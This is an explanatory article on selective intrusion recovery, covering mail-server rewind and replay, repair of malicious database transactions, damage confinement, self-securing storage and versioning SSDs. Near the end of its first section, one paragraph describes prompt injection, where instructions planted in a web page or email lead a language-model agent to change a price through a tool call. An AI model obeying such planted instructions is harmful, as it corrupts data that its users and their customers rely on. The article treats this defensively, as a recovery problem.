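# Selective recovery from intrusions: undoing an attacker's actions while keeping legitimate changes

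## Why restoring a backup is not enough

Selective intrusion recovery repairs a computer system after a break-in by removing the attacker's changes and keeping those of legitimate users, including changes they made after the attack. Since about 2000, researchers have built such systems for single computers, databases and web applications. Most of these use old copies of the data and a log that the system writes during normal operation.

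Selective recovery is needed because people keep working between a break-in and its detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, investigated during 2025. The median time from break-in to detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, it was 122 days. A company that restores its last clean backup after 14 days removes the attacker's changes but also loses two weeks of legitimate orders, letters and settings.

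In 2011, attackers broke into kernel.org, the site that distributes the source code of the Linux operating system. *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014) reports that the administrators noticed the break-in on 28 August, 17 days after it happened, and by then the attack had spread to several servers. The site stayed offline for more than a month. Its administrators were skilled security professionals, but they could only reinstall every suspect server and restore the latest backup from before the attack, losing all the data saved since that backup.

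### What official guidance recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American advice on handling such incidents. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), lists the usual recovery steps: restoring systems from clean backups, rebuilding them, replacing compromised files with clean versions, installing patches, changing passwords and tightening security controls. The victim may even have to replace hardware if the intruder is highly sophisticated and the full extent of their methods remains unknown. Its advice also includes checking a backup for signs of compromise before using it.

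Souppaya, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Ransomware Risk Management*, give the same advice about checking and also recommend keeping one copy offline or somewhere else the attacker cannot reach. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that attacked backup systems in 2025 and deleted backups from cloud storage, so that the victim had to pay or rebuild.

The guidance gives less detail on the work done since the attack. Nelson and colleagues ask victims to weigh timeliness, precision and reliability when they choose a recovery action, for example when deciding whether to restore only the affected files or all of them. *Data Integrity* (McBride, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), an older NIST guide, aims to help organisations find the correct backup version and identify which data changed and when. That works well enough for files the attacker altered, but it does not settle what to do about a file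 that an honest employee produced from the attacker's data.

### A price list, an invoice and a memo

Suppose a small firm backs up its shared drive on Sunday night. On Monday an attacker logs in with a stolen password and changes the price of a pump in the price list from $100 to $10. On Tuesday a clerk runs the invoicing program, which reads the price list and produces an invoice for 20 pumps that totals $200 instead of $2,000. On Wednesday a colleague writes a memo about the office kitchen. On Thursday somebody notices the wrong price.

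Restoring Sunday's backup would remove both the invoice and the memo, while restoring only the price list would leave the $200 invoice in the accounts. To remove the invoice and keep the memo, the firm needs an *action history*, a log of who read and wrote what, in order. Here the log would record that the attacker's session wrote the price list, that the invoicing program read it and wrote the invoice, and that the colleague's word processor wrote the memo. A recovery program can use this log to build a *dependency graph*, which shows which later actions used the results of earlier ones. The graph would link the attacker's change to the invoice but not to the memo.

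Repair starts at the *attack action*, the recorded action that began the damage. In the example, this is the change to the price list, though a real investigator would more likely pick the network connection through which the attacker came in. The program also needs a *checkpoint*, a copy of state saved at one moment, which it can use to roll back a file, a database row or the whole system. Sunday's backup can serve as the checkpoint here.

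One method then follows the graph forward from the attack action and puts a mark, called *taint*, on everything the attack may have influenced. It rolls back everything marked and leaves the rest alone. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that recovers files this way. Another method is *re-execution*. After rolling back the price, the program runs the clerk's invoicing step again on the repaired price list to get the result that step would have had without the attack. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system built on this idea.

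| Method | Pump price | Invoice for 20 pumps | Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore Sunday's backup | $100 | gone | gone |
| Remove everything tainted | $100 | gone | stays |
| Re-execute | $100 | stays, now $2,000 | stays |

Re-execution seems to work better in this example, where the attacker's change affected the invoice. Suppose instead that the invoice had been for hoses, whose price the attacker never changed. The log would still link the attacker's change to the invoice, because the invoicing program read the whole price list. This is a *false dependency*, a recorded link between two actions where the first did not change the outcome of the second. Taint-based removal would delete the invoice even though it was correct. A legitimate action that the recovery system wrongly undoes is called a *false positive*. A re-executing system would only waste some time computing the same total again,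 and it can avoid this with an *equivalence check*, which compares the action's inputs before and after repair and skips the action if they match.

The opposite error is a *false negative*, an effect of the attack that the recovery system misses. Suppose the clerk read the $10 price off the screen and told a salesperson, who typed it into a quotation. A log of file reads and writes would not contain that link, so the bad quotation would survive the repair. NIST's 2016 *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* gives a similar case, in which one person takes a result from one system and mails it to another person, who enters it by hand into a second system.

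Sometimes a legitimate action no longer makes sense in the repaired system. If the attacker had added a line for a pump that does not exist, and a manager had later corrected the delivery time on that line, the correction would have nothing to apply to once repair removed the line. This is a *conflict*, which a rule or a person has to resolve. Kim gives a similar example, in which an administrator changes the home directory of a user account that an attacker created.

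The customer may already have the $200 invoice, and a rollback cannot remove it from their inbox. The firm can instead take a *compensating action*, a new action that makes up for an effect it cannot roll back. In this case, it could send a corrected invoice and an apology. The University of Washington lecture notes *undo & selective replay* mention two large-scale examples: the cancellation of orders after the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices, and the free credit monitoring that followed a university data breach.

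These methods work only within the *recovery window*, the period for which the firm keeps its logs and old versions. Kutscher writes that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM have stayed undetected for nearly 400 days, while standard policy is to keep logs for 90 days. A firm in that position cannot see how the intruder got in or trace what followed.

### Rewind, repair, replay

In a simpler design that needs no dependency graph, an administrator rolls the whole system back to a point before the problem, fixes the cause, and replays everything users have done since. Brown and Patterson (2003) built this for an email server in *Undo for Operators*. They were more concerned with administrators' mistakes than with attacks, and cite studies that attribute roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error. In a typical case, an administrator misconfigures a spam filter and the server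 discards good mail for hours. Restoring a backup would bring back the old filter settings but not the lost mail.

The three steps are rewind, repair and replay. In rewind, the system restores all of the server's stored state, including the operating system, to an earlier point. In repair, the administrator makes any necessary changes, from correcting one filter setting to installing a new version of the mail program. In replay, the system runs the users' logged requests again on the repaired server, so the missing mail arrives again and passes through the corrected filter.

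The log comes from a proxy, a program that sits between the users and the mail server and records each request before the server handles it. Brown and Patterson call each entry a verb, and 13 kinds of verb cover the common operations of delivering, reading and filing mail. A verb records what the user asked for ("delete this message"), not the resulting changes to the disk. Copying those changes forward would overwrite the repair with the original corruption. Requests from mail programs often identify a message by its position in a folder, but positions shift when a repair adds or removes mail, so the proxy gives every message a permanent identifier.

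Replay can also contradict what users have already seen. For example, the spam filter may remove a message during replay that someone read on Monday. The system therefore keeps a fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the output during replay. If they differ, it takes a compensating action, usually putting a message in the user's mailbox that explains the change and apologises. A harder conflict arises when a user deleted a message because of what it said and replay then changes its contents. The system avoids destroying data when in doubt, so it cancels the deletion, informs the user and lets them decide what to do.

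A sender who receives a final notice that a message bounced may act on it, perhaps by telephoning instead, and delivering the message later could then do more harm than good. So when a delivery fails, the system sends a provisional notice at once and holds back the final one, typically for four hours, to give the administrator time to fix the server so that the message goes through.

Brown and Patterson tested their system on 2003 hardware, with a simulated load of 10,000 users at the daily peak. Logging added 62 milliseconds to an empty delivery session and 484 milliseconds to the median mail-reading session. After correcting for a bug that filled the log with garbage, they estimated that a 120 GB disk would hold three weeks of log for those 10,000 users. Rewinding took just under ten minutes, nearly all of it spent copying files. The storage device's own restore function took 8 seconds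 but was irreversible.

Replay was the main weakness. It ran at about 8.8 verbs a second, only 1.3 times the peak arrival rate of 6.7. That is fast enough for a mistake caught the same afternoon, but if an intrusion were found after 14 days of peak load, replay would take more than ten days. Real loads are lighter, and Brown and Patterson attribute most of the slowness to opening a new connection for every verb, which better engineering could fix. Still, replay time grows with everything users have done since the attack, even if the attacker did very little. For that reason, Kim rejects this kind of full replay as impractical for old intrusions. The tests measured only speed and storage, so they don't show how well administrators would manage a real recovery.

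Brown and Patterson thought the same system could perhaps undo a break-in. Kim and colleagues say it cannot, because an attacker need not use verbs at all. Someone who exploits a flaw in the mail server software, or guesses the administrator's password and logs in directly, never passes through the proxy. This objection seems slightly too strong for the rewind step, which would wipe whatever such an intruder had written to the server's disk, logged or not. But it holds for the rest of the process. Because the log has no entry for the break-in, the administrator cannot use it to work out how far back to rewind. Legitimate changes made outside the mail protocols, such as new user accounts, are also missing from the log, so they disappear along with the attack.

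An intruder with a stolen mailbox password causes the reverse problem. That intruder issues verbs that look just like the owner's, and replay will repeat them all unless someone picks them out by hand. Finally, an administrator who makes a mistake doesn't want to hide it, but an intruder may well try to destroy the logs and the old copies. A system meant to recover from attacks must therefore protect those records too, for example with storage that keeps old versions where even someone in full control of the computer cannot delete them.

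The same question now comes up for software that acts on its own. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system that generates text, chooses the steps toward a goal that a person has set. The model acts through tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding program to do something, such as read a file, send an email or change a database record. The model's context is the text it receives at each step, made up of its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into the context, for instance through a web page or an email that the agent reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. An agent with access to the firm's shared drive could change the pump price because of a prompt injection or an ordinary error, and the clerk would still compute an invoice from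 it on Tuesday. The attack action would then be a tool call, and a log of tool calls would provide part of an action history. The dependencies are harder to identify, because anything in the context may have influenced anything the agent did afterwards. A strict taint rule could therefore mark nearly all of the agent's later work as tainted. A model that runs again on repaired inputs may also choose differently for reasons unrelated to the repair.

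## Malicious database transactions: finding and repairing the damage

Databases suit selective recovery because they already divide work into recorded units called transactions. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database carries out completely or not at all, such as taking money out of one account and adding it to another. If a transaction fails partway, the database aborts it and uses a log of old values to undo its writes. If it succeeds, it commits, and its changes become permanent.

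Ordinary recovery never undoes a committed transaction. A database guarantees that committed changes survive a crash, and it cannot distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones. If an attacker logs in with a clerk's password and changes a price, that change is as durable as any the clerk makes. The cascading abort, a rule under which undoing one transaction also undoes others that read its results, covers only transactions still in progress, as Liu and Hao (2002) point out in *Efficient Damage Assessment and Repair in Resilient Distributed Database Systems*. Standard systems avoid the need for it by letting transactions read only committed data.

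Detection is too slow to prevent damage by catching malicious transactions before they commit. Liu reports in *Architectures for Intrusion Tolerant Database Systems* that Microsoft's database server could run over 1,000 transactions a second on early-2000s hardware, while detecting an anomaly typically took seconds or minutes. At that rate, a two-second delay would let about 2,000 other transactions commit, and any of them might have read data the attacker wrote.

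### Which transactions the attack affected

*Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* (Jajodia, Ammann and Liu, 2001) describes how to find and undo this damage. They did this research for the US Air Force and also published it as two journal articles, in 2000 and 2002. In their model, the attacker's action is a committed malicious transaction that an intrusion detector has already identified.

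The method uses the *reads from* relation between transactions. T2 reads from T1 if T2 reads an item after T1 has written it and no other transaction writes that item in between. These links form the dependency graph. A good transaction is affected if it reads from a malicious one or from another affected one.

A database runs many transactions at once, so "after" and "in between" need a definite order. Most commercial systems use strict two-phase locking, which gives the same outcome as running the transactions one at a time in the order they committed, so the log supplies the order.

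Suppose a database holds four items, x = 100, y = 50, z = 20 and w = 5, and six transactions commit in the order below.

| Transaction | What it does | Result | Reads from | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (malicious) | sets x to 900 | x = 900 | – | attack action |
| G2 | adds x/10 to y | y = 140 | B1 | yes |
| G3 | adds 5 to z | z = 25 | – | no |
| G4 | adds y to w | w = 145 | G2 | yes |
| G5 | doubles z | z = 50 | G3 | no |
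| G6 | sets x to 300 without reading it | x = 300 | – | no |

Before repair, the database holds x = 300, y = 140, z = 50 and w = 145. G2 computed y from the false x. G4 never accessed x, but it used the y that G2 had computed. Undoing G2 and G4 returns y to 50 and w to 5. G3 and G5 worked only on z, so z = 50 must stay. The value x = 300 must also stay because G6 had already replaced the attacker's 900 with a legitimate value, and restoring the old 100 would erase that update.

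The undo removes the legitimate work of G2 and G4 along with the damage. Re-executing them restores that work. With x = 100, G2 gives y = 50 + 10 = 60, and G4 then gives w = 5 + 60 = 65. The program must use the value x had just before B1. If it used the current value, 300, it would compute y = 80 and w = 85, which would not have occurred without the attack. Re-execution therefore needs old versions of the data as well as a record of the transactions, which is why Warp, a later system for web applications, combines row-level versions with query replay. The basic repair algorithms of Jajodia and colleagues stop at the undo, so someone would have to resubmit G2 and G4 in this example.

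### Repairing a database at rest

The simplest algorithm assumes that users stay out of the database while the repair runs. It makes two passes over the log. In the first, it reads forward and keeps a list of tainted items. For each malicious transaction, it adds every item that transaction wrote. If a good transaction that committed read any item on the list, the algorithm marks that transaction as affected and adds the items it wrote. In the second pass, the algorithm undoes the malicious and affected transactions in reverse order, using the old values in the log.

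In the six-transaction history, the list starts with x at B1, then gains y at G2 and w at G4. G3 and G5 read only z, which never appears on the list.

However, G6 breaks Jajodia and colleagues' assumption that no transaction makes a *blind write*, which is a write to an item the transaction has not read first. If the assumption held, any transaction that changed x after B1 would also have read the false x. The program would undo that change anyway, so restoring the old value could not erase good work. With G6, the plain algorithm would set x back to 100, erasing the correct value of 300. It would also leave x on the tainted list, so a later transaction that read 300 would become a false positive.

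Two extra rules solve this. The program should take an item off the list when an unaffected transaction overwrites it, and it should restore an item only if its current value came from a transaction it is undoing. Blind writes happen in ordinary use (a clerk makes one by typing a new address over the old one), so a practical tool would need these rules or similar ones.

The algorithm also needs a record of reads, which most commercial databases do not keep. They log writes and old values because crash recovery requires them. Jajodia and colleagues consider several ways to capture reads. Logging every read allows an exact repair but requires substantial additional storage and processing.

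A method with lower overhead is to work out the reads from the transaction's program. Many businesses run a small set of fixed programs and vary only the inputs. An analyst can write a template for each program that lists what it may read, and the repair tool fills in the inputs afterwards. In TPC-C, a standard benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, the payment program reads the warehouse, district and customer records that the clerk's input identifies. The template must cover everything the program could read, including in branches it did not take in a particular run. This creates some false dependencies and false positives, but it does not miss any affected transactions.

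The database can also maintain a dependency graph continuously, so that it is ready as soon as someone reports an attack. An administrator can limit the graph to the transactions most likely to need undoing, such as those that follow a risky software upgrade.

If the database is spread over several sites, no single site can find all the damage. In an example from Liu and Hao, one transaction reads the attacker's data at site A and then writes an item at site B. A second transaction reads nothing tainted at site A but reads that item at site B, where the log has no record that the first transaction was affected. Liu and Hao's algorithm therefore has the sites send each other the names of affected transactions until no new ones turn up.

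### Saving more transactions by rewriting the history

Undoing every transaction that read data changed by the attack can be wasteful. Suppose an attacker adds $100 to an account and the owner then deposits $10. The deposit program reads the false balance, so the graph marks the deposit as affected, yet adding $10 was correct whatever the balance. The two additions *commute*, meaning they give the same result in either order.

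Jajodia and colleagues use this fact to save such transactions. Their program rearranges the recorded history, moving good transactions in front of the malicious one wherever this doesn't change the final state of the database. The transactions that end up in front form the repaired history, and the program then removes the effects of the rest.

The basic test for a move is called *can follow*. A transaction T can follow a sequence R if nothing in R reads an item that T writes:

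T.writeset ∩ R.readset = ∅

The program moves a good transaction ahead of B1 if B1, and every transaction still between the two, can follow it. On its own, this test provably saves exactly the same transactions as the dependency graph. But the rewritten history also keeps the affected transactions in order, with the values they read. This lets the program look for more transactions to save with another test, *can precede*, which checks whether two transactions commute.

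Here is one of their examples, with starting values added: u = 30, x = 0, y = 100 and z = 0.

- B1 (malicious): if u is more than 10, add 100 to x and subtract 20 from y.
- G2: subtract 20 from u.
- G3: add 10 to x and 30 to z.

The database ends with u = 10, x = 110, y = 80 and z = 30. G3 read x from B1, so the dependency-graph method undoes G3 and keeps only G2. Rewriting keeps both. The program first moves G2 ahead of B1. Because G2 lowers u to 10, B1's condition would now be false and B1 would do nothing, so the program attaches a *fix* to B1, a note that B1 must use u = 30, the value it originally read. G3 can then move ahead of B1 too, because it adds 10 to x and 30 to z whatever B1 does. The order G2, G3, B1 gives the same final state as before.

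The program can now remove B1 with a compensating action that subtracts 100 from x and adds 20 to y. Or it can restore x = 0 and y = 100 from the log, which also erases G3's addition to x, and then re-execute only that line of G3. Both methods give u = 10, x = 10, y = 100 and z = 30, the state that G2 and G3 would have produced without the attack.

A fix can also stop two transactions from commuting. In another example from the report, one transaction adds 100 to x if y is above 200 and doubles x otherwise. Another subtracts 10 from x if y is above 200 and halves x otherwise. They commute as long as they read the same y. But if a fix makes the first use an old y of 150 while the second reads 250, the first doubles x and the second subtracts 10. Starting from x = 100, the result is 190 if the doubling comes first and 180 if the subtraction does. The can-precede test therefore has to take the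 fix into account.

The most elaborate version also checks for transactions that cancel an earlier one (*invert*) or make it irrelevant (*cover*). For example, a transaction that sets x to 300 covers an earlier one that set it to 900. With each added test, the new version saves at least as many good transactions as the previous one, and sometimes more.

How much this helps depends on the application. A bank whose transactions mostly add and subtract fixed amounts could save many of them. In the six-transaction history, the method would not save G2, because the amount G2 added to y came from the false x. The basic test would also give the wrong result for G6. Because G6 reads nothing, B1 "can follow" it, and the rewritten history would end with x = 900. The authors therefore exclude blind writes here too, although they write that the method can be adapted to them.

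Rewriting also requires someone to know what each program does and establish which pairs commute. Removing transactions by compensating action requires a compensating program for each kind of transaction, which some systems do not have. The alternative, restoring old values and re-executing single lines, works only if each statement updates at most one item and no transaction updates the same item twice.

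### Repairing while new transactions arrive

Shutting down the database makes repair easier, but many businesses cannot do without it for long, and Liu points out that a shutdown may be what the attacker wants. Jajodia and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that runs while users keep working. A repair manager reads the log forward from the attack as users add new entries at the end. Whenever it finds a malicious or affected transaction, it submits an undo transaction, which the database runs alongside the users' own. Users cannot read an item that the manager has identified as tainted until it is clean.

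The repair has to move forward through the log because the log may never stop growing, but restoring old values in this order can bring back damage that has already been repaired. Suppose a seventh transaction, G7, adds 10 to y at the end of the six-transaction history. The old value logged for G7's write is 140, which is itself a result of the attack. A backward repair would restore 140 first and then the correct value, 50, when it undid G2. A forward repair would restore 50 first and then put 140 back. The manager avoids this by skipping any item that an earlier undo transaction has already cleaned.

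A cleaned item can also become damaged again. A user's transaction may read the false w before the manager restores it, then write its result into y after the manager has cleaned y. So the manager records the log's length when it cleans each item. It undoes any transaction that read the item before that point, because that transaction may have used the false value. Transactions that read the item later used the correct value.

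If users' transactions spread damage faster than the manager repairs it, the repair may never end. If the manager is faster, the repair will finish, and the manager can detect when it does. The repair is complete when the manager has undone every malicious transaction, no tainted items remain, and its scan has passed the points in the log where it cleaned the tainted items, so later transactions can have read only clean values. Liu suggests slowing new transactions during a heavy attack to help the repair catch up, which means worse service for everyone.

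### ODAM: a test on a commercial database

Luenam and Liu's *ODAM* describes a prototype of this algorithm for Oracle 8.1.6, a commercial database server. The prototype had about 20,000 lines of code and needed no changes to Oracle. Oracle's log format is confidential, so the prototype kept its own log. A trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a table changes, recorded each write with its old and new values. One $500 deposit, which changed a balance and added a line to the list of transactions, produced six such records and a seventh for the commit.

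Triggers do not fire on reads, so to track reads ODAM used a program called the Mediator, which sat between the applications and the database and monitored every command. It matched the commands against stored patterns to identify the type of transaction. When the transaction committed, another component used the template for that type to work out which fields it had read. An intrusion detector identified the malicious transactions, and a repair manager found and repaired the damage.

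The tests used a database of 10,000 records and simulated transactions. The database server had two 800 MHz Pentium processors, and the repair manager ran on a single 600 MHz machine, so the absolute times mean little today. The relative slowdown is more informative. It shows how much longer an average transaction took with ODAM running:

| Transaction size | Quiet database | Busy database |
|---|---|---|
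| Small (5 reads, 2 writes) | 11–20% | 10–30% |
| Large (15 reads, 10 writes) | 37–68% | 30–50% |

Luenam and Liu call this impact very small, which seems to understate it for the large transactions. They expect less delay in real applications, where one command often combines several reads and writes. The time to repair an item rose with the number of transactions and with the number of items each transaction read from the one before it. When other users kept the database busy, repairs in the second of these tests took 70–150% longer for large transactions and 145–165% longer for small ones.

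In the tests of a busy database, ten simulated users ran transactions that slowed the machine but produced no entries in ODAM's logs. The repair manager had nothing more to scan, so we can conclude little from the results about whether repair could keep up with damage spreading through a busy system. The prototype also had no protection against tampering. An attacker could disable it by disabling the triggers, or make it undo good transactions by altering the stored transaction patterns.

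### Confining the damage first

Closing off tainted items works only once the repair manager has found them. Until then, users keep reading false values and writing new ones, which prolongs the search and spreads the damage further. In *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance*, Liu and Jajodia instead propose immediately blocking every item that might be tainted, then releasing those that prove clean.

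The initial block is quick because each item carries the time of its last update, so the system doesn't need to search the log. When the detector reports a malicious transaction, the system denies access to every item that transaction wrote and every item updated since it committed. The remaining items must be clean, because damage spreads only through later writes. The system also aborts transactions in progress that have already read a blocked item.

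Suppose the detector reports B1 from the six-transaction history just after G6 commits. The system blocks all four items, although only y and w hold false values. It then scans the log and releases an item only when it reaches the last transaction that wrote it and finds that transaction unaffected. It releases z at G5 and x at G6, while y and w stay blocked until the repair has restored them. G3 also wrote z and is unaffected. Releasing z at G3 would be safe in this history, but in another an affected transaction could have written z after G3. No damage can spread after the initial block, so the repair has a fixed stretch of log to process and is certain to end.

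Scanning the full log is slow, so Liu and Jajodia first run faster but rougher checks. One uses only the types of transaction. In the TPC-C benchmark, a malicious delivery transaction cannot affect a transaction that enters a new order, because deliveries don't write anything that new orders read. An analyst can work out such facts in advance, which lets the system release whole columns of data at once. Another check also uses the transactions' actual inputs. Judged by type alone, any two deposits at a bank appear to depend on each other, but two deposits with different accounts, tellers and branches do not. The full scan then settles the remaining cases.

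Confinement reduces availability, which Liu and Jajodia measure as the share of items that users can still reach. In the small example, availability drops to zero at first. In a real database, it depends mainly on how long the attack went unnoticed. If detection takes two seconds, confinement blocks two seconds of updates, but at Kutscher's median of 14 days it blocks every record changed in two weeks, which in an active business could be most of the records people need. Confinement therefore looks practical only for attacks that are detected quickly.

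A looser version blocks only items with a high estimated chance of damage. For instance, if 6 of 10 past attacks reached a group of items and damaged 20% of the group on average, the estimate for each item is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The system leaves the group open if this estimate is below a chosen threshold. Users keep access to more of the database, but some damage escapes the block, and the repair again has to trace it through new transactions.

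Liu and Jajodia were still building their prototype, also on Oracle. In preliminary tests with simulated data, the proxy that intercepts users' commands alone added 10–30% to response times, and they expected the access checks to add more. Oracle's permissions at the time applied to whole tables or columns, so the proxy also had to block access to individual records.

Liu describes another way to limit the spread, which starts before anyone is sure of an attack. The system lets a suspicious user keep working but stores that user's changes as separate versions that nobody else can see. It discards those versions if the user turns out to be malicious and merges them into the main database if the user is innocent. The merge can create conflicts, for example when the suspicious user and a trusted user have both changed the same item, and the system resolves them by undoing some transactions.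 Liu cites an earlier simulation in which this loss was about 5%.

Attackers can also target the repair itself. Yu, Zang and Liu warn in *Defensive Execution of Transactional Processes against Attacks* that rolling back and re-executing legitimate transactions slows the system and exposes it to denial-of-service attacks, which aim to make a system unusable. A false alarm has a similar effect because the system blocks and undoes legitimate work. If the detector misses a malicious transaction (a false negative), the damage stays in the database.

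All these methods assume that the attacker works through transactions. Liu considered such attacks the main threat to databases, because insiders with valid accounts carried out most attacks at the time. An intruder who takes over the operating system can bypass the transaction log, just as an intruder could bypass Brown and Patterson's mail proxy.

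## Self-securing storage: keeping old versions out of the intruder's reach

Most recovery systems, including ODAM, depend on logs and old versions that an intruder with administrator rights can usually delete or falsify. Taser and Retro, which repair single computers, assume that their logs survive the attack. *Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2000) described a storage device that would make this assumption much safer.

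The S4 prototype was a storage server that other computers used over a network. An intruder might control any of those computers, including its operating system, so S4 recorded every request and kept every old version of every file for a guaranteed period, whatever commands arrived. If an intruder deleted a file, it disappeared from the current view, but its contents stayed on the disk and could be recovered within the guaranteed period.

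The protection comes from separating the device from the computers it serves. An ordinary server runs many services, and a flaw in any of them may let an intruder in. S4 accepted only 19 kinds of command, such as read, write and delete. An intruder would have to break into the device itself to destroy the old versions. Strunk and colleagues compare this to breaking into a disk drive's built-in software. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it with real attacks.

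### How S4 keeps every version

Some earlier file systems also kept old versions, but they generally saved one only when a program closed a file. S4 creates a new version at every modification, because a compromised computer could make many changes without reporting that it had closed the file. Snapshots, which copy the whole disk at intervals, would miss a break-in tool that an intruder installed and deleted between two of them.

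S4 stores data in a log structure, writing new data sequentially into free space instead of over old data. It therefore never has to move an old version before a write, and it can combine many small changes into a few large writes. A background program called the cleaner frees an old version's space only once that version is older than the recovery window.

The harder problem is metadata, the information about where a file's contents are on the disk. In a very large file, the main record leads to the data through up to three levels of pointer blocks. A new version of one data block has a new address, so the pointer block above it must change, and then the one above that. A conventional versioning system could need four new blocks and a new main record for a single small update. In early experiments, this made disk use grow up to fourfold when a program modified a large file.

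S4 instead writes one short journal entry with the locations of the old and new data. For 1,000 changes to a 4 KB block deep inside a large file, the conventional method would write about 16 MB of blocks, while S4 would write 4 MB and 1,000 short entries. To reconstruct an old version, the device works back through the file's entries. It also saves a complete copy of the current metadata from time to time, so normal reads don't require going through the entries. Other journaling file systems delete the entries after saving such a copy, but S4 keeps them for the whole recovery window.

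The device also keeps an audit log of all requests, with the user and computer that sent each one. Only the device can write to this log. The log provides an action history that includes reads, which most database logs lack. It takes little space, needing one disk write for about every 750 requests in the worst case.

To restore a file, a user requests the version from a certain time, and the device copies it forward as a new version. Restoring deletes nothing, so an intruder who misuses the restore function cannot destroy data with it. An administrator can also read log messages that the intruder erased.

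An intruder could use three commands to defeat the scheme. One changes the length of the recovery window. The other two erase old versions created between two given times, either for one file or for all files. Administrator rights on an ordinary computer must not be enough to run these commands. Strunk and colleagues suggest requiring a physical switch on the device or a well-protected cryptographic key.

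Keeping everything also preserves files that people wanted to get rid of, such as an embarrassing picture. S4 lets users hide old versions of their files from everyone except the device's administrator, but users cannot erase those versions before the window ends. If they leave the versions visible, an intruder with their password can read them.

### Speed and the length of the recovery window

Strunk and colleagues tested S4 on a 600 MHz Pentium III server with a 9 GB disk, so only the relative speeds matter today. One benchmark imitated a mail server, with 20,000 transactions on 5,000 small files, and another unpacked and compiled a program. S4 was about as fast as a FreeBSD file server that kept no old versions. The audit log slowed these benchmarks by 1–3% and slowed a test that read many small files by 7.2%.

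The cleaner slowed the system more. With current files filling 60% of the disk, continuous cleaning slowed the mail benchmark by 43%. With old versions filling another 20%, the estimated slowdown rose to 53%. Strunk and colleagues attribute only the 10-point difference to keeping history, since any log-structured system needs a cleaner, and so put the total slowdown from the security features below 13%. That is a fair comparison between log-structured systems, but someone moving from an ordinary disk would also notice the other 43% whenever the cleaner ran at a busy time. Strunk and colleagues expected it to run mostly when the disk was idle.

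The length of the recovery window follows from a simple division:

recovery window in days = space for old versions ÷ data written per day

Strunk and colleagues estimated how long a system could keep old versions if it set aside 10 GB of a 50 GB disk for them, using daily write volumes from three published studies. A file server that wrote 143 MB a day could keep them for about 70 days. A dozen researchers who together wrote 110 MB a day could keep them for about 90 days, and a busier Windows workload of 1 GB a day could keep them for 10. These estimates assume that every write replaces existing data, so they are slightly low for systems that mostly create new files.

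Storing only the differences between versions and compressing them would extend these periods, though S4 did not yet do this. In a trial on a week of daily copies of S4's own source code, the technique fitted about five times as much history into the same space. The same ratio would give the three workloads 50 to 470 days of history, but source code is unusually easy to compress.

The same division shows how much space a longer window would need. *Enabling Secure and Efficient Data Loss Prevention with a Retention-aware Versioning SSD*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhu, Stillman and colleagues, lists the daily writes of several recorded workloads, including three from a university. The table shows the space each workload would need, without compression, to cover the detection times Kutscher reports: the 14-day median, the 122-day median for espionage, and the nearly 400 days of the BRICKSTORM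 intrusions.

| Workload | Written per day | 14 days | 122 days | 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 1.8 GB | 25 GB | 220 GB | 720 GB |
| Home directories | 3.8 GB | 53 GB | 464 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Mail server | 141.5 GB | 2 TB | 17 TB | 57 TB |

A long window is therefore practical for the first two, but the mail server needs 2 TB of spare space to cover even an intrusion of median length, and half of all intrusions last longer.

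### Filling the space on purpose

An intruder who cannot delete old versions can try to push them out by writing junk data. S4's test network carried 100 megabits (12.5 MB) a second, so junk would fill a 10 GB history in about 13 minutes if the disk could keep up. Normal per-user storage limits don't help, because the device itself creates the old versions.

Strunk and colleagues reject three things the device could do once the space is full. If it erases the oldest versions, the intruder succeeds in destroying data. If it stops keeping new versions, the old data survives, but administrators can no longer follow the intruder's actions or separate them from later legitimate changes. If it refuses further writes, nobody can work. Deleting versions that seem unimportant is also risky, because an intruder could exploit the selection rule to hide their actions.

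They try to keep the space from filling up by having the device look for probable abuse and slow down requests from the computer responsible. This gives an administrator time to step in while other people continue to work. They had not tested this and wrote that experience would show how well it works. It seems likely to work against a flood of junk from one machine but less well against a patient intruder. Someone who doubled the 143 MB of daily writes in the first example would cut the time the space lasts from 70 days to 35, and might not attract attention.

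### Old versions inside solid-state drives

S4 needed a special storage server, but solid-state drives (SSDs) already keep overwritten data for a time. An SSD must erase flash memory before writing to it again, and it can erase only large blocks at a time. When a computer overwrites a file, the drive therefore writes the new data elsewhere and marks the old data as invalid. The old data remains until garbage collection, a clean-up process inside the drive, erases the block. The drive's firmware, or built-in software, controls this process separately from the computer's operating system.

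FlashGuard, from 2017, used this property against ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment for the key. The survey *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) explains that FlashGuard's designers assumed ransomware reads a file before encrypting it, so the drive kept any data that a computer had read and then overwritten. FlashGuard therefore misses attacks that overwrite files without reading them.

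Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2019) went further in *Project Almanac* and built a drive that keeps all overwritten and deleted data. The drive stores each piece of data with the time it was written and the location of the previous version, so it can trace earlier versions. When idle, it compresses old versions by storing only what changed. If garbage collection starts to take too much time, the drive erases some of the oldest data, but it guarantees at least three days of history.

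In tests with recorded workloads from companies and a university, the recovery window ranged from 3 to 56 days. Average response time rose by 2.5% when the drive was half full and by 5.8% when it was 80% full. Wang and colleagues also ran 13 ransomware samples and restored the encrypted files within a minute in each case.

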